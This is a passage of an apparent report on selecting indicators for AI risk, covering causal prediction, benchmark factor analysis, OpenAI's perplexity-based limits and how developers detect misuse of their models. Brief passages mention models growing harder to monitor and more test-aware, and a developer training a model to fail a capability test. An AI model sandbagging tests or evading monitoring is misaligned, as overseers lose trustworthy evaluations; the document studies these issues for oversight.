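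A team can correct the estimate of incidents based on attempts by also measuring the success rate, since incidents are attempts multiplied by that rate. Measuring only one of the two leaves out a direct cause of incidents, which is another reason to pair a key risk indicator with a key control indicator, as SaferAI proposes.

Whether an indicator causes the harm matters most when a team wants to reduce the harm by changing the indicator. If newspapers printed fewer stories about break-ins, the estimate based on those stories would fall, but there would be just as many incidents. Fewer attempted break-ins, however, would lead to fewer incidents.

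### Do causes predict better in practice?

The most direct test of whether causal variables predict better in new settings found against them. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt trained models for 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, then tested them on groups or settings not used in training. For each task, they used the research literature to identify the variables that almost certainly influence the target. In the diabetes task, for example, only four of the 25 variables qualified, including education and past smoking.

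In all 16 tasks, models that used every available variable were more accurate than models that used only the causes of the target, both in the original setting and in the new one. Their accuracy also fell less between settings. Adding effects of the target, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved predictions in new settings.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that many of the supposed causes were among the variables whose relationship with the target changed most. In the income data, these included place of birth and race. For many of the other variables, the relationship hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some variables or lacked data on other causes.

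That explains why the models with every variable did best, but it also makes the causal principle hard to test. If every unstable variable counts as a mislabelled cause or a sign of a missing one, no result can contradict the principle. Nastl and Hardt argue that data of this kind are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, though they don't claim to have refuted the theory itself. Their point about the assumptions is the more useful one for a team choosing indicators.

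Machlanski and colleagues also ran an artificial test in which causes did better. They generated data from this equation:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal variable, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in the training data. A model that uses both x and r does better than one that uses only x if s is still 1 in the test data, but worse if s changes to −1.

To see how large the change has to be, consider a simple version with one r, where a and b equal 1 and x, r and the noise are independent, each with a variance of 1. The model with both variables has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the model with only x has an error of 1 + s². The errors are equal when s is 0.5, so a team should keep r unless its relationship with y loses more than half its strength. Taken literally, though, the equation makes r a cause of y as well, so the test shows that unstable relationships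 hurt predictions whether or not they are causal.

Hidden common causes are another possible explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hidden variable affects both the target and an observed cause, and has a different average in each setting. The target rises with the observed cause within every setting, but a model trained on all the settings together learns that the target falls as the cause rises. Something similar could happen if a team compared AI companies. Each company might have fewer incidents when it spends more on safeguards, while the companies that spend the most have the most incidents because they have the most users.

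Reddy and colleagues show that adding a proxy for the hidden variable can improve predictions in new settings. In the example of AI companies, the number of users would be a useful proxy. A variable that isn't a cause can therefore make an estimate more robust, which contradicts the simple advice to keep only causes.

But Weisberg, Pontes and Thoma (2018), in *Testing for Feature Relevance*, argue that a stable association must rest on a causal link of some kind. The indicator may lie on the causal path to the outcome, be an effect of something on that path, or share a cause with the outcome. One exception is an association that comes from how a team chose its cases. If investigators check only accounts that have many flags or a complaint against them, checked accounts with few flags will all have complaints, even if flags and complaints are unrelated among users in general.

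### Better statistical selection

Several methods reduce the problems with copies and chance findings described in the previous section.

*Conditional importance* shuffles a variable only among cases with similar values of the variables it correlates with. A team would shuffle refused requests among accounts with a similar number of total requests, so no account would end up with more refusals than requests. An indicator that predicts the harm only because it correlates with another indicator then loses most of its score. The method needs enough accounts in each group, and if two indicators are nearly identical, both can score close to zero.

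*Knockoffs* are artificial copies of the indicators. Each copy has the same correlations with the other indicators as the original, but adds no information about the target. The software keeps an indicator only if it scores clearly higher than its copy. This lets the team limit the expected share of false finds, for instance to 10% of the indicators it keeps. To make the copies, the team must know how all the indicators vary together. One version doesn't require this knowledge, but it assumes that the target is a linear function of the indicators plus bell-curve noise, and it usually needs at least twice as many cases as indicators.

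*Stability selection* repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps the indicators that appear in most of them. Under certain assumptions, including that the method is equally likely to pick any irrelevant indicator, there is a limit on the expected number of false finds:

expected false finds ≤ q² ÷ ((2π − 1) × p)

Here p is the number of candidates, q is the average number selected from each half, and π is the share of halves in which an indicator must be selected. With 100 candidates, 10 selected each time and a required share of 90%, the limit is 100 ÷ (0.8 × 100) = 1.25 false finds. But if the lasso picks a different member of a correlated group each time, every member may fall short of 90%, and the team would then lose the whole group.

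All three methods help a team find a set of indicators closer to the Markov blanket, but they don't show which of those indicators are causes. Traffic would pass all three, because it adds information that the other indicators lack and would do so in almost every half of the data.

### Searching for causes in existing data

*Causal discovery* algorithms are designed to identify which variables cause which. The method of Peters and colleagues requires data from several settings, such as different periods or countries. It fits a formula for every possible set of candidate indicators, checks whether the errors have the same distribution in every setting, and reports only the indicators common to all the sets that pass.

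Suppose both attempts and media interest rise between two periods. Attempts would pass the check, because they lead to incidents at the same rate as before. Press reports alone would fail, and so would a formula with no indicators, because incidents have risen. Every set of indicators that passes includes attempts, so the method classifies attempts as a cause.

If its assumptions hold, the method can keep the chance of wrongly identifying any variable as a cause below a chosen level, such as 5%, but it often identifies no causes. If nothing relevant changed between the settings, the empty set passes and the method identifies none. Peters and colleagues prove that it can find all the causes under certain conditions, for instance if someone has intervened separately on every variable except the target. In some cases a single well-placed intervention is enough. Ten candidates form 1,024 possible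 sets, so a team with a long list has to narrow it down first.

Without different settings, even unlimited data may not reveal the direction of cause and effect. Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues (2023), in *DRCFS*, give a simple example with bell-curve distributions:

- X causes Y: X has a variance of 1, and Y is X plus noise with a variance of 1.
- Y causes X: Y has a variance of 2, and X is half of Y plus noise with a variance of 0.5.

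In both cases X has a variance of 1, Y has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. The data look exactly the same. Quinzan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the target doesn't affect any of the candidate indicators. Safety teams can't assume this about flags, bans or incident reports, because misuse causes all of them.

*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that analysts can rarely use the data at hand to confirm what a causal discovery procedure has found. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better than those the researchers chose themselves.

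### A few dozen AI models are not enough

Many causal discovery methods assume that the data include every common cause of two or more variables. This rarely holds for AI models. Computing power, training data and the developer's skill affect almost every test score, and developers publish little about the last two. Scores on unrelated tests will therefore rise together from one generation to the next. A team could easily conclude that skill at mathematics causes skill at hacking, even though better training improved both.

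The methods also need far more cases than exist. Yu, Liu and Li note that the number of cases some algorithms need grows exponentially with the size of the blanket. Five yes-or-no indicators have 32 possible combinations, so 40 models would provide about one for each combination, but ten indicators have 1,024 combinations.

Other tests work better with small samples, but still not well enough. Suppose a team wants to know whether an indicator still correlates with the target when ten other indicators are held fixed. With 40 models, the team can distinguish the correlation from zero only if it is above about 0.36, compared with about 0.03 for 5,000 accounts. Forty models also amount to fewer than 40 separate cases, because many models are versions of one another.

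Causal discovery is therefore more promising for account data than for capability tests, although account data still have hidden common causes, above all users' intentions. For capability tests, a team will usually have to rely on its threat model and experiments to decide what causes what.

### Testing on later periods

A random split of old records can't show whether an indicator will survive a change, because both halves come from the same conditions. A test on a later period can. The team would:

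1. record each indicator as it stood on the day the team would have used it, which excludes leaks such as the hours investigators later spent on an account;
2. choose the indicators and fit the formula using only verdicts that investigators had reached by a cut-off date;
3. leave the formula alone and use it to make estimates for the following period;
4. investigate a random sample of accounts from that period and compare the results with the estimates;
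5. move the cut-off date forward and repeat.

This would have exposed the formula that combined flags and traffic, which looked perfect until the engineer changed the filter.

The main burden is the new investigations. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how many new cases a team needs to choose between formulas trained on old data. For linear formulas, the number depends on the gap, Δ, between their average squared errors under the new conditions. The best methods need a number of cases proportional to 1/Δ, and no method can reliably do better. Picking the formula with the lowest error in the new sample may require a number proportional to 1/Δ². If Δ is 0.05 and the target has a variance of 1, these figures are 20 and 400, each multiplied by an unknown constant.

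Large failures are therefore easy to detect, while small ones may go unnoticed for a long time. Kostin and colleagues also show that large changes tend to create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions have changed a lot. A team can wait to decide whether to trust only causes. It can prepare one formula with the likely causes, another that adds effects it expects to stay stable, and a third with all the indicators, then use a small sample of new cases to choose among them.

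Passing a test on a later period doesn't prove causation. Prepaid card use would pass for as long as fraudsters kept using the cards. The test also covers only the changes during that period, and the team has to investigate accounts the same way throughout. If the team revises the formula after seeing the results, it needs another period for a fair test.

### Changing something on purpose

The best evidence of causation comes from an experiment, such as a *randomised uplift trial*, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without an AI model. Random assignment makes skill and motivation similar in both groups on average, even if nobody measures them. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, that is evidence that the model caused the difference.

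Such trials need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. The biology trial described earlier had 153 participants in all, so a result of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out a rise of that size. Researchers also have to use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and the result applies to the models, tools and kinds of people they tested.

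A single trial measures the effect of access to a model but doesn't show whether a benchmark score is a good indicator of that effect. To find out, researchers would have to run trials with several models and see whether those with higher scores provide more uplift. Even then, a developer could lower a model's score by training it to fail the test, without making it any less useful to a criminal.

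### Which answer applies?

The answer depends on what the team will do with the indicator and on what is likely to change:

- If the team wants an estimate and conditions are stable, it can use any indicator that has held up in later periods, whether or not it is a cause.
- If the way harm becomes visible may change, for instance because of a new filter or more press coverage, the team should rely more on causes.
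- If the way causes lead to harm may change, for instance because of new safeguards, the team should rely more on effects or measure the safeguards too.
- If the team plans to reduce harm by changing the indicator, the indicator must be a cause, preferably with an experiment to support it.

A team that doesn't know what will change should watch at least one cause and one effect of the harm. In the break-in example, the two estimates agree when attempts double and disagree when only media interest or only the safeguards change. The team should investigate when the estimates disagree, but the estimates can also agree and both be wrong. If safeguards halved the success rate while media interest doubled, both estimates would still be 100, but the true number of incidents would be 50.

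## Can one general measure stand in for many capability tests?

Because computing power and training affect almost every test score, a safety team could track one general number instead of dozens of separate ones. Perplexity is one such number, and OpenAI wants to base shared safety limits partly on it. How well this approach works depends on how closely dangerous capabilities follow the general trend.

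### How to extract a common factor

The usual starting point is a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. *Principal component analysis* rescales the columns so that every test has the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. This sum is the first principal component. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

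If p tests all have the same positive correlation c with one another, the first component explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (p − 1)c) ÷ p

With six tests and a correlation of 0.8, the share is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the standard benchmark scores of about a hundred public models. The first component explained about 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within a family of similar models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. They also helped predict more complex abilities from the results of weaker models, such as GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions. All the models were older than today's reasoning models, so the percentages may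 be different for current systems.

A large first component can also appear simply because scores on all the tests rise over time. For example, the average scores on two tests might both rise by 10 points a year for five years, while within each year the models' scores on the two tests are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation over all five years would still be 200 ÷ 225, or 0.89. A general score would then show roughly when a developer built a model, but it would not help identify which of this year's models is best at hacking.

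### What the common factor leaves out

A seventh test, perhaps of whether a model resists manipulation by users, might be uncorrelated with the six above. The first component would then still explain a respectable 71% of the variation in the whole table, but none of the variation in the seventh test.

The first component also depends on how many tests cover each subject. Suppose a table has ten coding tests and two biology tests, with a correlation of 0.8 between tests of the same subject and 0.4 between tests of different subjects. The first component explains 81% of the variation in each coding test but only 28% in each biology test. With six tests of each kind, it would explain 62% in every test. A "general" score can therefore be mostly a coding score when coding tests outnumber the others, and there are many more public tests of coding than of dangerous biology.

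Correlation also makes a long list of tests less informative than it looks. Ten tests whose scores all correlate at 0.8 with one another reduce random error in an average about as much as 1.2 independent tests would (10 ÷ 8.2). If a model passes its alert threshold on all ten, the team has much less evidence than ten independent warnings would provide. Correlated variables also dilute one another's importance scores. A team with one good general measure would usually learn more from a test of something different, such as laboratory troubleshooting, than from another similar test.

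### Epoch's index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and real tables have many gaps because old and new models seldom take the same tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem with a method similar to *item response theory*, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which are related by this formula:

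expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Software finds the capability, difficulty and slope values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 73% and a model at 160 should score 88%. Models at 180 and 190 should score 98% and 99%, a gap too small to separate them reliably. A harder benchmark could separate them, and scores from models tested on both benchmarks make it possible to place the two on a common scale.

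The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its September 2026 page about that model. The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra means that Astra does much better across Epoch's benchmarks, but it can't be converted into a measure of how much more Astra would help a criminal.

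A single capability value also hides differences between developers. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), also from Epoch, found a second component that separated Anthropic's Claude models from others. The Claude models were better at acting as agents than their general level suggested, and weaker at vision and mathematics. Many cyberattacks require a long series of actions, so a team that relied on the general level could underestimate how useful such a model would be to an attacker.

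### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Correlation with general capability is a particular problem for tests meant to measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. They collected dozens of models' scores on common capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which explained about three quarters of the variation, as a capability score. They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score across the models.

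Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For tests of whether models avoid common misconceptions and recognise moral judgements, the correlation was around 0.8, so general capability could account for nearly two thirds of the variation in scores. Correlations were weaker or negative for tests of whether models flatter users or resist *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers report these correlations and focus on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

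This is good advice for key control indicators. If a company reports that its new model scores higher on a safety test, readers should know whether any equally capable model would have done the same. But a strong correlation with general capability is not a flaw in a key risk indicator. Knowledge that could help someone make a weapon tends to grow with general knowledge, and scores on a test of that knowledge should reflect the growth.

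A test that correlates highly with general capability can still measure safety, because a model that understands instructions better may make fewer dangerous mistakes. Some of the correlation may also come from time alone, as in the five-year example, since models have improved at many things at once. Low correlations are often uncertain. With 40 models, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.56.

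More recent experience supports the view that some aspects of safety don't improve with capability. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking models' alignment to keep getting worse, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. These are a developer's judgements about its own models, not a repeat of Ren and colleagues' test. If they are right, a team should be less confident in its safety tests as a model's general capability score rises.

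### Predicting a benchmark from a few questions

Correlations also exist within benchmarks, where models that answer one question correctly tend to answer certain others correctly. Testers can try to save money by asking a new model only a few of the questions and using its answers to predict its score on the whole benchmark.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a small subset of the questions. Each method, tested on 19 benchmarks, learns from other models whose answers to every question are already known. Some methods choose the subset carefully, but a simple alternative that picks questions at random and fits a regression to predict the missing results beat most of them.

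The methods worked best when the new model resembled the old ones. When the new model was more accurate than all the old ones, the methods' advantage dropped sharply, and no existing method consistently beat the plain average score on a random set of questions. One likely reason is that no earlier model solved the hardest questions, so the data contain no pattern that could show which stronger models will solve them.

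Zhang and colleagues introduced a method that corrects the regression using its errors on the sampled questions. If the regression predicts 70% for the whole benchmark and 68% for the sampled questions, but the new model scores 80% on that sample, the method adds the 12-point difference to the benchmark prediction, giving 82%. This consistently beat the average score on a random sample, even for stronger models, but the gains were modest and still depended on similarity between models.

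These failures affect the most capable new model, which is the one a safety team most needs to assess. The random average is still unbiased for such a model, but it is imprecise. With 50 questions and a true score of 80%, its standard error is nearly 6 percentage points, so a team with a threshold at 85% would need to ask many more questions to tell which side of it the model is on.

### What perplexity measures

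OpenAI's proposed general measure doesn't use benchmark questions at all. Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Later stages train it to follow instructions, use tools or reason step by step. Perplexity measures how well the model that comes out of pretraining, the *base model*, predicts text that was not in its training data:

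log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives the tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, their product is 0.04, whose natural logarithm is −3.22. Dividing by four and dropping the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.80 and a perplexity of about 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

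Pachocki's essay of 22 November gives OpenAI's log-perplexity values from GPT-3.5 onwards. The table converts some of them into the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
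| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

### The case for perplexity

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Pachocki notes that the ones used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated around the time of GPT-4. Developers have tracked perplexity throughout this period. Tracking it also doesn't require anyone to guess which skill will appear next, whereas a team with a list of tests can miss a dangerous ability that isn't on the list.

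Pachocki is especially worried about AI systems improving pretraining. He thinks a rush of such improvements is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. Perplexity would reflect better pretraining whether people or machines had discovered it, whereas training compute doesn't always reflect better algorithms. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one. The blogger thezvi quotes the post in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

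OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" in its 30 November proposal for shared thresholds. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. Pachocki's example of sufficient progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

### Gains that perplexity misses

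Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity on OpenAI's own graph, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and then improved a great deal.

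Over the same years, Epoch's index, which uses the scores of finished models, rose by about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, more than half of its 41-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. A team watching only perplexity would have seen little change while models became far better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made most of those gains without coming close to breaking the agreement.

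Some of the graph's shape may also come from how OpenAI took the measurements, as Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects. thezvi doubts this but notes that there was little test text, and that OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI may not have corrected the graph for that change.

The link between perplexity and particular abilities is weaker than the table suggests. Pachocki matched values to abilities after the models existed, and he stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. He expects important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. thezvi asks how much of the relationship with mathematics exists only because everything has been improving. A few values from one company aren't enough to tell, since almost any steadily improving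 measure would line up with the same abilities.

Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity is hard to interpret because equal drops may represent very different amounts of progress. Some text is unpredictable, so the lowest possible perplexity is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If the minimum for OpenAI's test text were 0.50, a drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the remaining avoidable error. If the minimum were 0.65, the same drop would remove 64%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

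According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind also say that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. A model can predict what people will write without distinguishing true statements from false ones. This matters more when choosing a reliable assistant than when monitoring dangerous skills, because some harmful uses, such as fraud, don't require truthful output.

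### Comparing laboratories

A shared limit needs values that are comparable across companies. Mint notes that perplexity can help compare models when testers use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Companies currently use different texts and divide them into tokens differently.

A model's tokenizer affects its log-perplexity. Suppose one model divides a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, so its total error is 250 × 0.80 = 200. Another divides the same text into 200 tokens and has the same total error, but its log-perplexity is 1.00. The models predict the text equally well, yet the second appears about as weak as GPT-3.5. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting *bits per byte* instead, which is the total error in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Both models score 0.29 on this measure.

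That solves the problem of tokenizers but not the problem of which text to use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the values come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. A model trained on more code could do better on this text without being more capable overall. In a footnote, Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. A common limit would need a broader set of texts that no developer had used in training.

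Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison so far. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokenizer, and Suleyman reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. He said this was close to the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October he had told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model than Sol's, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If he meant the same Microsoft model both times, the published result supports a rough tie better than a clear lead. This shows why published numbers are useful even when they come from the companies themselves. But Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's text a special case, and most competitors won't have it.

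Other developers could begin by publishing the values for their own successive models, which thezvi considers the most important information at first. A series from one company would show outsiders when its pretraining had sped up, even if they couldn't compare it with a rival's. Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes more companies will follow OpenAI. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, and thezvi thinks securities law may keep it from releasing comparable figures until at least 14 December 2026, because it recently sold shares to the public.

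### Checking a shared limit

Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's values because the company calculated them on internal code that outsiders don't have. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays this objection from TechCrunch. An independent auditor could in principle run the base models on secret texts and publish only the results. The auditor would need access to models that companies guard closely, and would have to test them during training if the limit were meant to stop a developer before it finished a more capable model.

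OpenAI hasn't proposed such an arrangement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Reuters found that Pachocki's essay also did not specify the monitoring milestone required for going further, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The second proposal would make the first threshold depend on monitorability but doesn't offer a test for it.

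Without those details, perplexity is more useful as a trigger for further tests than as a limit on its own. A developer could commit to running its full set of dangerous-capability tests, and looking for new abilities, whenever a base model's perplexity falls below a stated value. Pachocki similarly calls for shared ways to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range by the time anyone first uses them. A developer whose model is still above the agreed value would also have to run the hacking tests, because later training can make a model much better at hacking without changing its base model's perplexity.

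## Which signs of misuse hold up outside the data they were chosen on?

Most misuse begins after a developer has finished its capability tests. The developer then has to use its own records and outside reports to work out who is using the model to do harm. It chooses its warning signs from misuse it has already found, and later offenders may not show them.

### What a company can see

Investigators can start from a single request, one account's behaviour over time, links between accounts, or information from outside the company. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic gets leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources.

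| Where investigators look | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | Openly harmful content | A harmful purpose behind ordinary requests |
| One account over time | Repeated tasks, stated aims | Work done elsewhere |
| Links between accounts | Several accounts run by one group | A person working alone |
| Reports from outside | Effects on victims and audiences | Harm that nobody has noticed |

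Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that began when an automatic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for altering the chikungunya virus. The classifier stopped every exchange about the application, but investigators kept looking because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, and the blocked request was most useful as a lead to it.

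Other operations consist mostly of requests that look harmless. An app studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked with at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and nobody could tell from a conversation alone that the studio was deceiving users and charging them for it. A Russian procurement manager's requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches also looked routine individually. But for some orders the manager cited contracts from Russian government and defence customers, and briefings to the manager's director explicitly described the work as evading European trade controls.

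An account's history can reveal more. One man in Bangladesh used a program that asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions. Members of three Iranian propaganda operations named their institutions and roles in their conversations. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a similar case that OpenAI found in October 2026. The operators of a Russian campaign used ChatGPT to write internal reports that mentioned their fake research centre in Latin America. The campaign used the models mainly to write such reports, according to OpenAI's statement in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*.

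People can still write false things about themselves. OpenAI could not confirm all the campaign's claims, and the operators had asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for. An investigator who trusted the operators' reports would have overestimated the campaign's reach.

Links between accounts can expose a group, but they can also implicate people who have done nothing harmful. Anthropic traced about 70 apparently independent news sites to one operator because they shared hosting. The sites also published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. In another case, Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group developing software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. If a team trained a classifier on all nine as examples of misuse, most of those examples would be ordinary freelance programming.

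A link to a suspicious institution is also weak evidence of misuse on its own. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Outside evidence fills some of these gaps. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to an account behind a radio propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that led from AI-generated social media posts to a fake institute with copied academic work and an index skewed in Russia's favour.

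Google has a further advantage because it owns Mandiant, which helps organisations after break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Mandiant's work, Google's AI model Gemini, and the group's research. Google can therefore start from a victim and find attackers who never used Gemini. It also identified an attacker with a *zero-day exploit*, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. A later update listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page also covers misuse of other companies' tools.

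Each company sees only part of most operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that some operators use several AI models. One developer might see only a translation job while another sees the plan it belongs to.

### Looking for patterns without reading everything

Reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, gives analysts summaries instead. A language model first describes each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts, so that analysts can't use a summary to identify an individual.

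Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to mass-produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules. Because such a system only shows groups above a minimum size, it suits misuse that many accounts repeat and could miss one person planning something much worse. Analysts also depend on the model's descriptions, and a false explanation for a request may lead the model to put the request in a harmless group.

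### Signs of an operator and signs of misuse

Some of these signs identify a particular operator, while others identify a kind of misuse. Requests for exactly 15 headlines at a time could help Anthropic recognise the man in Bangladesh if he returned, and the company has built detections around his operation's behaviour. But looking for that number might miss another fake-news producer who asks for ten headlines and flag an honest publisher who asks for 15.

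Invented journalists are a more general sign of misuse than the size of a batch, because anyone running fake news sites has a reason to invent the staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both found operations that used them. The sign is also more closely tied to the deception itself, so it should hold up across more operators. Monitors still need context to interpret it, because novelists also invent journalists.

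Nobody can calculate likelihood ratios for these signs from the companies' reports, because the case studies describe only accounts that investigators had already judged harmful. Descriptions of how a case began are also often vague. Of the first six of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, one began with an outside tip, two with "internal detections" and three with investigations by Anthropic's staff. Most of these descriptions don't identify the first sign that raised suspicion.

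### Why reported misuse is the misuse that was caught

The largest set of cases comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk actors, who now differ in how they organise AI systems to carry out an attack (*orchestration*). Anthropic then updated its classifiers and expanded its detection of high-risk behaviour.

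The 832 accounts also include only those that Anthropic caught. If Anthropic is less likely to catch the skilled attackers who do the most damage, skill will seem less important among banned accounts than it is among all attackers.

Detection can distort the mix of cases too. Suppose people misuse 1,000 accounts, and 200 of them run teams of AI agents while the other 800 use ordinary chat. The company catches 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second:

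| | Misused | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of agents | 200 | 120 |
| Ordinary chat | 800 | 80 |
| Share using agents | 20% | 60% |

An analyst who looked only at banned accounts would conclude that most misuse involves teams of agents. If the company responded by improving its detection until it caught 90% of the accounts that misuse such teams, it would catch 180, and their share of bans would rise to 69%. The increase would look like a trend in misuse even though misuse hadn't changed.

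Editors then publish only some of the cases investigators caught. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has more case studies on covert influence operations than on scams, but scams could still be far more common. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but not of how common it is.

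A company could estimate how much misuse its detectors miss by investigating a random sample of the accounts that none of them flagged. Suppose it has 990,000 such accounts, checks 2,000 and finds one misused. Its best estimate is 495 missed accounts, but the 95% range runs from about 12 to 2,800. A useful estimate would need a much larger sample, so investigators would have to read the conversations of many people they had no reason to suspect. They would also miss any misuse that looks innocent even on close reading.

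### Wang and colleagues' test of probes

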